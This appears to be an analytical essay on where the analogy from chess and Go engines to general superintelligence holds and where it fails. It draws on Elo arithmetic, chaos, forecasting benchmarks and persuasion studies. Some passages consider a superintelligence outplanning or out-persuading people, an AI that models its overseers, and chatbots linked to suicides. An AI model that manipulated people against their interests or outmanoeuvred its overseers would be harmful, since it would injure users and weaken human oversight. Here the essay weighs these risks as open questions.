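# Where the analogy from game-playing AI to general superintelligence breaks down

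## How do chess and Go programs work, and what do people infer from them about superintelligence?

A game engine is a program that plays a game such as chess or Go. The best engines are now far stronger than any human player. The turning point in chess came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go followed in March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. According to Aske Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play* (2026), specialists had thought a win like this in Go was at least ten years away.

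A superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has lived alongside one, so people reason from the closest thing they have experienced, which is usually a chess or Go program. They have done this since about the time such programs began beating top players. Plaat recalls that after AlphaGo's win, lecture audiences asked what it meant for the future of the human race. Plaat thinks that answering them surely takes more than an understanding of game-playing programs. How much more depends on what the programs do and what games are like.

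### How the programs choose a move

Most strong engines combine search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with evaluation, which assigns a number to a position according to how good it is for the player. An engine needs both because it cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. It looks ahead some distance, evaluates the positions where it stops, and works back from those numbers to choose a move. Alan Turing proposed this design in 1952, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

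DeepMind's AlphaZero keeps the two parts but learns its evaluation from scratch. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method, which runs in a loop.

At its centre is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable parameters, written θ. The network takes a board position s and returns two outputs, (**p**, v) = f_θ(s). The first, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, that suggest which moves deserve attention. The second, v, is a number that estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. Before training, the parameters are random, so both outputs are useless.

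The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses both outputs. The program runs many short simulations from the current position, each following one branch of the tree of possible continuations. At every step it favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, moves that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and moves it has not yet tried often. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program adds the result to a running average for each move along the path. During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move. By the end it has visited some moves far more than others, and each move's share of the visits becomes its probability in a second list, **π**. This list is normally better than the network's first guess, **p**, because lookahead has corrected that guess.

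The next step is self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides using the search just described. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, again −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then has two training targets, the list **π** that the search produced there and the game's result z.

Retraining closes the loop. The program adjusts θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as it can:

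l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, which is large when the network predicted a win and the game ended in a loss. The middle term shrinks as the network's move probabilities **p** get closer to the search's probabilities **π**. The last term, weighted by a constant c, keeps the parameters small to discourage the network from merely memorising its games. With the adjusted network, the search finds better moves, which improves the games and the next round of training targets. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at OpenAI, explained the effect of self-play in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). He said that the opponent immediately uses whatever the program discovers against it, so the opponent is always exactly as strong as the program.

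In chess, AlphaZero repeated this loop for nine hours and 44 million games, using about 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, the engine that had won the 2016 computer championship. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Silver and colleagues also applied the same algorithm, with almost all its settings unchanged, to Go and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and it beat the leading programs in both. DeepMind had given it almost no information beyond the rules of each game.

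Stockfish is a free engine that volunteers have developed since 2008. The version AlphaZero played against contained a great deal of human chess knowledge. It evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features chosen by people, such as the value of the pieces, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. To search for moves, it used a form of alpha-beta search, as Stockfish still does. The program assumes that each side will choose its best move, and it abandons a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. This greatly reduces the work without changing the answer. Stockfish's programmers also added many rules of thumb about which lines to follow further and which to cut short. The engine examined about 70 million positions a second, while AlphaZero examined 80 thousand and used its network to choose which ones.

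The contrast has since faded. Stockfish's developers added a small, fast neural network in 2020 and removed the last of the handwritten evaluation in 2023. In its notes on version 18, the Stockfish team reports a speed of over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Today's Stockfish therefore combines the older kind of search with an evaluation derived indirectly from self-play.

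### How large the gap is

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the scale on which chess players measure all this. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

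Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises this to 0.64, and a 200-point lead raises it to 0.76. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten. With d = 800, the exponent is −2, so E = 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The weaker player can then expect about one point from a hundred games, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

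Stockfish is rated roughly 850 points above the best human chess player. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with 2804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The month before, Stockfish had about 3650 on CCRL, a list that rates engines by their games against one another. That difference gives Stockfish an expected score a little above 0.99 points per game. The estimate is uncertain, though, because Elo ratings compare players within one pool. The humans on one list do not play the engines on the other, so nobody has calibrated the two scales through regular games.

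The limited direct evidence points the same way. In 2014 Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish. He had help from an older engine in two of them, and in the other two he had the white pieces and Stockfish started a pawn down. Stockfish won each pair by 1½ to ½. It has improved a good deal since, and its developers now say it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

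By the same formula, AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against another engine, or 64 points out of 100, correspond to a lead of about 100 Elo. Scientific American's *"Superhuman" AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 in DeepMind's longer match of 1,000 games, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50. Strong chess players draw most of their games, and Silver and colleagues note that draws compress the Elo scale. Even so, the gap between the best humans and the engines is many times the gap between one top engine and another.

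### What people conclude from it

After seeing AlphaZero's games, the Danish grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen told the BBC, "I always wondered how it would be if a superior species landed on Earth." Nielsen was talking about chess, but others take the comparison literally. They infer that a superior system's choices will be hard to understand, that people will have to decide whether to trust it without following its reasons, and that it may or may not have weaknesses that a weaker party can use.

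Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is the fullest recent argument of this kind. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has reached the "top tier", above which players differ only in style. When an International Master, Mr. Assi, visits the town, Humman puts his own chances against him at 40 per cent. A young woman called Tessa looks up the odds and finds that he would need a rating of about 2330 against a master's 2400, which is far above his level. Humman loses and blames luck. He cannot tell where the game turned, because the position looked fair to him until he lost his last rook. He then suggests that he and Assi play as a team, reasoning that every player has different strengths, so his must cover some of Assi's weaknesses.

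Tessa's reply is the story's central philosophical argument. She grants that there is no single number inside a player's head. She then imagines taking every position likely to arise between two players, comparing the moves they would make, and drawing an arrow towards the player with the better move. The arrows will not all agree, but if the players are clearly unequal, about nine in ten will point the same way, which is why one crude number predicts the results so well. One player can therefore be simply better than another, even if the details are complicated. She argues that the same is true of minds, and that denying it because intelligence is not a single line would also imply that a human is no smarter than a squirrel.

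The story touches on each of the three lessons. Humman does not understand what beat him, although anyone could have predicted his loss without predicting the moves. He refuses to accept from the results alone that Assi is the better player. Tessa concedes that Assi probably has weaknesses that other masters might find and exploit, but it does not follow that Humman can find them. She says humans would be in roughly the same position against a superintelligence.

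Yet a remark by Yudkowsky's chess master, Assi, complicates the comparison. Turning down Humman's offer of a partnership, Assi says he is sure Humman knows many things that he doesn't. Humman has nothing to teach him only in chess, because the possibilities of chess, though endless, "are not as wide as the Earth". One player can be just better than another in this smaller universe. Taken at face value, the remark means that total superiority is possible because the game is narrow, and it leaves open whether anyone could be so consistently superior across everything that people do.

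Tessa tries to close that gap with reasons that may be good but don't come from chess: a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person, split into copies that share what they learn, and improve its own code, while a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on twenty watts. The chess example in the story supports a narrower point. Humman's premise, without his pomposity, is that no competent mind can be simply better than another. I think the chess example refutes this, because a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that general.

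Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide readership, lists board games in its opening chapter among the things AI already did very well. According to the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online summary of the book, the chapter concludes that tasks people thought intellectually demanding, such as board games, turned out to be easy for AI, while tasks that seem easy to people, such as identifying objects, turned out to be hard. On this reading, a chess engine is weak evidence about general ability, because excellence at chess turned out not to require it. Software now identifies objects routinely, so that part of the conclusion is out of date, but the point about board games still holds, since the chess engine Stockfish can only play chess.

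Some researchers doubted from the start that much would carry over from games to other problems. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine. Other sceptics add that looking as far ahead as engines do is possible only where the rules never change. Judging between these sceptics and Yudkowsky requires specifying how games are unusual.

### Four features of games

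The rules of chess and Go are fixed and known, so AlphaZero's search can use them to work out exactly which position follows from any sequence of moves.

Every game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a program can determine which with almost no computation and no human judge.

Chess and Go are closed worlds, meaning that the description of the state and the list of legal actions contain everything that can matter. In chess, AlphaZero represents the state as the recent board positions plus a few facts such as castling rights, and it represents every possible move with a list of 4,672 entries.

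Finally, the game-playing program has no model of its overseers, the people or systems that train, test, monitor and can correct an AI. AlphaZero takes in board positions and outputs moves and evaluations, so its play can't depend on who is watching or what they intend to do with it.

A fifth feature of chess and Go is that both players see the whole board. Murray Campbell, one of the scientists behind Deep Blue, gave this as a reason why board games were a logical place for AI research to start, Scientific American reported. But it matters less than the other four features. In 2017 a poker program called Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals over 20 days without seeing their cards. Poker hides information but resembles chess and Go in the other four ways: the rules are fixed, the chips determine the result, nothing outside the table affects it, and Libratus had no representation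 of the researchers who built it.

### What an argument by analogy needs

An argument by analogy takes something true of a familiar case and concludes that it will also be true of an unfamiliar one. Its strength depends on whether the features that make the claim true in the first case are also present in the second, not on how many similarities the two cases have.

In Yudkowsky's story, Humman cites Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to support the offer of a partnership. Under this law, two countries can gain from trade even when one of them is more productive at everything. Tessa answers with an example in which one country needs an hour of labour to make a sausage and two hours to make a bun, while the other, which has machines, needs two minutes for a sausage and one for a bun. If they exchange sausages for buns one for one, both gain. The poorer country gets a bun for one hour's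 work instead of two, and the richer country gets a sausage for one minute's work instead of two.

The gain, however, depends on conditions that Ricardo's law assumes, such as cheap transport. If one country were on Mars, the rocket fuel would cost more than the food is worth. The law is correct, but Humman's proposal also fails to meet one of its conditions. Assi would need longer to explain a chess problem to him than to solve it alone, and would then have to check his answer.

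The same check applies to lessons from engines, including Yudkowsky's. One such lesson is that a general AI might outgrow human scientists in hours, because AlphaZero went from random moves to surpassing Stockfish in four. AlphaZero could do this partly because it had a great deal of computing power, which a general AI could have too. But it also spent only about 40 milliseconds on each training move and could determine the result of every game immediately from the rules. A researcher testing a new drug waits months or years for a result, and may then argue about what it means. AlphaZero's speed is therefore poor evidence about how fast a general AI would master medicine. A general AI might still master it quickly by some other route, such as learning from experiments people have already done, but the argument would then have to rest on that route rather than on chess.

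## What does a machine gain from rules that are fixed and fully known?

The rules of chess determine exactly what each move leads to, so a program that knows them can check a plan many moves deep before making a move. If the plan turns out badly, the program has lost only a little computing time. A general or a surgeon cannot test a plan this way.

Given the rules, a program needs little else to play decent chess. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a student project from 2001. His team wrote a program that listed every four-move sequence from the current position and scored the final positions by counting pieces, with nine points for a queen and five for a rook. It checkmated their professor during the class presentation. The program's only chess knowledge beyond the rules was the piece values,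 but the rules were enough for it to compute positions four moves ahead without error.

Exact rules also help with learning. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), point out that a program in training can return to the same chess position repeatedly and try a different move each time. Nobody can reset the real world this way, which matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a learner finds out how well it did only after H steps, and at each step it has a probability q of running into a dead end. The share of attempts that reach the end is (1 − q)^H, or about six in a thousand when q is 5% and H is 100. AlphaZero could waste most of its attempts because it played millions of simulated games, but a company that has to launch a real product for each attempt could not.

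### How small errors add up

Outside games, a planner has to rely on an approximate model of the world. Suppose the model predicts the result of each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that it is right about every step of an n-step plan is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 60% for 50 steps and 37% for 100. A chess program's model predicts the result of every move correctly, so this probability stays at 100% however long the plan is.

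Chess programs make mistakes in estimating how good a position is, but never in working out which position follows from which moves. More computing power keeps helping because a deeper search replaces some of the estimates with exact consequences. Lee makes the same observation about games with perfect information and simple, deterministic rules, and doubts that it holds for much else.

The 60% figure usually overstates the handicap, because it is the probability that a plan fixed in advance goes exactly as predicted, and people seldom plan that way. A driver who finds a road closed takes another one. An agent that checks the world after each step and plans again needs its model to be right only about the next few steps, as long as it can recover from mistakes. Compounding error does the most damage to plans that can't be corrected along the way, such as a surprise attack that has to work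 the first time.

### Pinball

Even perfect knowledge of the rules doesn't guarantee good predictions. Heninger (2023) demonstrates this in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* with an idealised table on which three round disks stand in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two is at least 5 cm. The ball moves without friction at a constant speed and rebounds perfectly, so the rules involve only school geometry. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

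Now take two possible paths of the ball that run parallel, a tiny distance db₀ apart. Let θ be the angle between the ball's direction and the line from the disk's centre to the point where the ball hits, so that a head-on hit has θ = 0. A ball travelling a distance b to the side of the head-on path hits the disk where b = R sin θ. The two paths therefore hit at angles that differ by dθ = db₀ / (R cos θ). Since a ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrives, the paths leave the disk with an angle of 2dθ between them. They then travel at least a distance L to the next disk, and by that time they are at least 2L dθ apart. As cos θ is never greater than 1, the new gap is

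db₁ ≥ (2L/R) db₀ = 5 db₀

Every bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by at least five. Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the diameter of an atom. After 12 bounces the error is at least 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of the disk may miss it. After 14 bounces the error is at least 61 cm, wider than a standard pinball table.

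Aiming more precisely than to within an atom doesn't get around this limit. At that scale, quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain, so the path still becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that the limit holds for any intelligence, however good its simulation and equipment.

Improvements short of that limit don't help much either. With a launcher accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre, a player can predict the ball's path for about five bounces. Making the launcher accurate to the width of an atom, which is 100,000 times better, adds only seven more. The planner with the 99% model gains much more from better accuracy. If it cuts its errors to a tenth, it can plan about ten times as far ahead with the same reliability, while the same improvement gives the pinball player less than one and a half extra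 bounces.

Chess is also sensitive to small differences, since moving a pawn by one square can turn a win into a loss. But each pawn on the board occupies a definite square, so the program's copy of the position contains no hidden error that could grow as the game goes on. An engine's perfect foresight therefore depends on an exact description of the present as well as on exact rules. A pinball player has the rules but can't describe the ball's present state exactly.

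This implies less for a superintelligence than it may seem to, because a capable agent can steer away from chaotic situations. Heninger describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them, avoiding the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. An agent can sometimes remove the instability as well. A pendulum balanced upside down soon falls over, but vibrating its pivot fast enough holds it upright, and nobody needs to predict which way it would have fallen.

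Chaos also limits an AI's human opponents, who would face the same unpredictable weather and markets. The AI would need only to predict somewhat further ahead than they do. Some people plan much better than others despite chaos, so it doesn't make superior planning impossible. The argument from chaos would be decisive if people had already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world. The pinball calculation is irrelevant to whether they have, and the steady progress of science suggests they haven't.

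### Is most work like chess?

Chaos is one reason to doubt that skill at planning in games carries over. Another, according to Lee, is that most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge as on computing power. Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks and would learn little from another 180, because they mostly repeat what she knows. Lee suspected in 2023 that, for the same reason, AI would level off near human performance on many tasks. Going further takes trial and error in the physical world, which is slow and needs other people's help. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials in the search for a light-bulb filament.

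Lee also argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, doesn't transfer from one use to another. Knowing a lot about French literature won't help an AI design rockets. Lee therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, built by or with the organisations that hold the relevant knowledge, rather than one system that is better at everything.

Lee put the point about trial and error to Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that works despite the designer's uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without anyone measuring them. Professional pinball players use the same strategy. Lee accepts that AI might suggest new approaches to nanotechnology, the example they were discussing, but thinks a good idea is about 1% of the work. Neither has a measurement of how much experimenting a cleverer design could save,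 and the amount surely differs between fields.

Fixed, fully known rules let a machine learn from exact simulations, which is how AlphaZero acquired its judgement. One reader of Lee's essay objected that the real world also follows simple rules, those of physics. The reader added that chess is far too large to search completely, and that chess programs succeeded by learning rules of thumb through trial and error, as people do. This is right about how engines work, but no one can simulate a patient or a market from the laws of physics.

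Lee's expectation of a plateau has clearly failed in mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, which no amount of reading textbooks would have achieved. But mathematics, like chess, has fixed and known rules, and a reasoner can work out their consequences without waiting for an experiment. Lee's explanation of computer chess should therefore have led us to expect this progress, even if Lee's remarks about textbooks suggested otherwise.

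Barak and Edelman raise a different objection, arguing that better information processing brings diminishing returns as the planning horizon gets longer. Their example is weather forecasting. Elaborate computer models beat simple methods over days and perhaps weeks, but beyond that they do no better than the seasonal average. Economic forecasting seems to follow the same pattern. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to have a large advantage in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and a much smaller one in setting the strategy of a company or a country. They add that people competing with a long-range AI planner would have AI tools of their own.

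As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, chief executives of large companies about 0.85 and members of parliament about 0.7. Barak and Edelman reason that if this kind of ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the average.

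These figures are weak evidence, because companies and voters choose leaders for many other qualities, and the men in the sample differ from one another far less than any of them would from a superintelligence. The weather example is stronger, but it shows only that foresight is limited. A company can do well for decades by making slightly better decisions than its rivals each month, without predicting the market ten years ahead. An AI that made better short-term decisions could build up a long-term advantage in the same way.

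In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute machines' lead in chess mainly to speed. Chess rewards long, fast calculations, and most tasks don't. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in many other areas chance makes some error unavoidable, which they call "irreducible error", and that trained people are already close to that minimum.

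In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: limits of computation, as in chess; limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A faster thinker gains most where computation is the obstacle, but Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess."

It is hard to tell an intrinsic limit from a human one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where earlier methods had stalled at around 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Slow calculation had not been holding people back, yet they were still far from the lowest possible error, and nobody could have known that from the plateau alone. This is why it is somewhat useful that Narayanan and Kapoor committed themselves to two predictions. They wrote that AI would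 not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Forecasting

The best evidence on forecasting comes from Metaculus, a website where people predict public events. It runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their strong records on the site, and a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the spring 2026 round, in which the two teams had 99 scored questions in common. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

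On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every comparison since 2024:

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
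|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals give a 60% probability to something that then happens, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

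The Forecasting Research Institute runs another comparison, ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The reported parity came about a year sooner than the institute had
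 projected in an earlier estimate, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, of mid-2027.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. The systems now answer different questions from the humans, and the institute corrects for this with a statistical adjustment that it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. It also reports a complaint that if enough systems try, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. These are fair criticisms of ForecastBench. The Metaculus tournament avoids the most serious one, because its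 professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and its result is nearly the same.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, having written a year earlier that they couldn't compete. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the public leaderboard of the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, showed a bot in the lead on 20 August, with about 661 points to the best human's 621. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged in November that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. One remaining challenge is conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. These matter a great deal to a planner, who has to compare the results of different actions.

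Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction still holds, but barely. AI has matched trained humans and has not clearly outperformed them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people's forecasting error is already near the lowest possible, the bots should now stop improving. The evidence so far can't show whether they will, since the change between spring and summer was too small to be significant.

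A result from ForecastBench fits the idea of a floor. For its market questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the scores of 527 forecasters, human and AI, and found none that reliably beat that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Perhaps the market price already reflects most of the predictable information. The benchmark may also have too few questions to reveal a small advantage.

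In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters at about 70%. One of his estimates of how far it could go uses chess. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give the human the advantage again. By Alexander's account, engines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds to three. That is about three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. He then supposes that the best possible AI forecaster would have a similar lead, three times the gap between Metaculus's professionals and Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team.

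On these assumptions, if a prediction market gave 50% to an event that was going to happen, the AI would on average give it 62%. Two estimates based on other comparisons give 54% and 56%. Alexander says that some of the inputs are guesses, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable, but they illustrate a difference between chess and forecasting. A lead of this size wins almost every chess game, because a game consists of dozens of decisions and small advantages add up, while on a single forecast it amounts to 12 percentage points. An AI that could act on thousands of forecasts might still build a much larger advantage.

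### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised experiments that ask people only whether they believe a claim after talking to an AI. In some of the tests they discuss, the AI tried to get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Doing so costs them money, but people often give to charity without any pressure.

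*AI is Not Normal Technology* says that events are already proving the prediction wrong. Its main evidence is a controlled study from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-to-one debates. This is a real advantage, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the study doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The essay also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. Those cases are serious evidence that chatbots can contribute to harm, but they can't show whether an AI is better at this than a manipulative human, which is what the prediction is about.

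Barak and Edelman are sceptical of the persuasion prediction. They point out that greater intelligence doesn't always bring influence, since it helps a person little in talking a dog out of a bone. But the dog is a poor guide to adults, who can follow an argument and can therefore fall for a false one. On this evidence, the prediction remains open.

### When the rules change, or nobody supplies them

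Chess engines have never had to handle a rule change in the middle of a game. If a programmer changed a rule, the search could use the new one at once. But the evaluation would still reflect positions played under the old rules, and might misjudge positions under the new rules until the program was retrained.

Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained small learning programs by self-play, mostly on simplified versions of poker. A second program, the attacker, then learned which legal action to take away from the player in each situation, always leaving at least one. In the largest game, which has 5,531 situations for the player, the player's average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions available, −0.63 when actions were removed at random, and −3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. Kujur concludes that self-play agents are brittle when someone targets their options.

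Part of the loss comes from having fewer options. In a smaller poker game, agents that kept training under the attacker's restrictions scored −2.65. Agents that trained from scratch under the same restrictions, with no old habits to unlearn, scored −2.71. If rigid habits were the main problem, the fresh agents should have done better. Similarly, even an adaptable chess player will do badly if they lose the right to move the queen whenever it matters most.

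Another of Kujur's experiments supports this reading. On a five-by-five grid, one program tried to reach a goal while another tried to intercept it. With every move available, the first program scored +0.70. When Kujur removed the upward move everywhere and let the program train under this stable new rule, it found other routes and scored +0.71. When the attacker chose which move to remove at each point, and kept taking away the one the program needed, the score fell to −0.58. The programs and games were tiny, so the results are only weak evidence of how a frontier model would cope.

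ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests frontier models on small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. At launch, the foundation reported that humans could solve all of the games and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

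An AI can master a game without being given the rules. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of how chess unfolds and played about as well as AlphaZero, which had the rules built in. A general AI would therefore not need to be given the world's rules before it could begin to plan.

An AI would still need to discover the rules, and ARC-AGI-3 makes that unusually easy because each game's rules are consistent and a failed experiment harms nobody. In medicine, a failed experiment can injure a patient. In business or politics, the people an AI is studying may change their behaviour once they notice what it is doing, as Kujur's attacker did. An AI that can work out an unfamiliar game in an afternoon has a real advantage in these fields, but it can't experiment there as freely.

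## What does a cheap and unambiguous result provide, and what takes its place outside games?

Learning from an experiment requires knowing how it turned out. In chess, the result of a game takes almost no time or computation to obtain, nobody disputes it, and it is the goal itself rather than a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. These three properties help in different ways, and many fields outside games have one of them without the others, though people tend to treat them as a single advantage.

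Because scoring a game takes little computation, a program can collect a great many results. AlphaZero scored its 44 million training games without human help. A human referee who spent a minute on each game would have needed about 84 years of nonstop work.

Because nobody disputes the results, they contain no errors for the program to learn. Suppose a judge scored every game +1 or −1 and picked the wrong winner with probability ε. If the true result is z, the average training target would be (1 − 2ε)z, so a 10% error rate would shrink the signal to 80% of its size. The program would need more games, but it would still learn which positions win. A judge who always favoured attacking play would do more harm, because extra games would teach the program that bias more thoroughly. Agreement about results also lets weak players check strong ones, since anyone who knows the rules can count Stockfish's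 wins without understanding its moves.

When people want a program that wins, training it harder to win can't lead it away from their goal. But a chess teacher wants games that a pupil can learn from, and winning is only a proxy for that.

### Detecting a small improvement

Suppose a programmer changes an engine and wants to know whether the new version is 10 Elo points stronger. By the Elo formula, it should then average about 0.5144 points per game against the old version, instead of 0.5. The programmer has to find this difference of 0.0144 among the ups and downs of individual games. If no game ends in a draw, every result is 0 or 1, and the standard deviation of a single game is about 0.5. The average of n games then has a standard error, or typical random error, of 0.5/√n. By a common rule of thumb, a difference counts as real once it reaches two standard errors:

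2 × 0.5/√n = 0.0144, so n ≈ 4,800

Draws reduce the scatter in the results, so fewer games are needed. If 72% of the games end in draws, as in AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, about 1,350 are enough. Without draws, the test needs 4,800 games, which a cluster of computers can finish in 16 minutes by running 100 at a time at 20 seconds each. A true 10-point gain would still miss the threshold about half the time, so a careful tester would play perhaps twice as many games, which would take another quarter of an hour.

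A 10-point Elo gain is too small to notice by watching a few games, but 85 such gains add up to the gap between the best human and Stockfish. Because game results take little effort to obtain, programmers and training algorithms can keep small improvements and discard changes that only looked good.

Suppose a minister changes how a country's schools teach reading, and ten years later reading scores have gone up. Family incomes, phones and the test itself have also changed, and nobody can observe what the scores would have been without the minister's decision. If the results of such decisions vary as much as those of chess games, the random error in a single result is about 35 times the effect of a 10-point Elo gain. An adviser with slightly better judgement than the minister could help the country a lot and never be able to prove it. Trials in randomly chosen schools would help, but they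 take years, and test scores are only a proxy for what parents want from a school.

A very large advantage is much easier to detect than a small one. A player rated 800 points higher wins nearly every game, so a handful of games is enough to show who is stronger. If a superintelligence were that much better than people at policy, its record might become convincing after a few decisions. Detection is harder when a system has to reach that level by small steps, because a person or an algorithm has to recognise each step as an improvement.

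### From proofs to policy

Other fields share the properties of a game result to different degrees. This table puts them in rough order, starting with the most game-like.

| Field | Cost of a result | Agreement about it | Gap between result and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Seconds of computing | Complete | None, if the goal is to win |
| Computer-checked proofs | Minutes to hours of computing | Nearly complete | Small: the formal statement must match the intended one |
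| Code with tests | Seconds to hours of computing | High | Moderate: tests cover only some uses |
| Laboratory science | Days to years, plus materials | Fairly high after repetition | Often large: cells in a dish stand in for patients |
| Research judgement | Months to years | Low | Large: reviews and citations stand in for importance |
| Policy | Years, often with one attempt | Very low | Large, and people disagree about the goal |

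Mathematics has become more like chess because computers can now check proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is the most prominent program for this, and also the language in which people or AI systems write the proofs.

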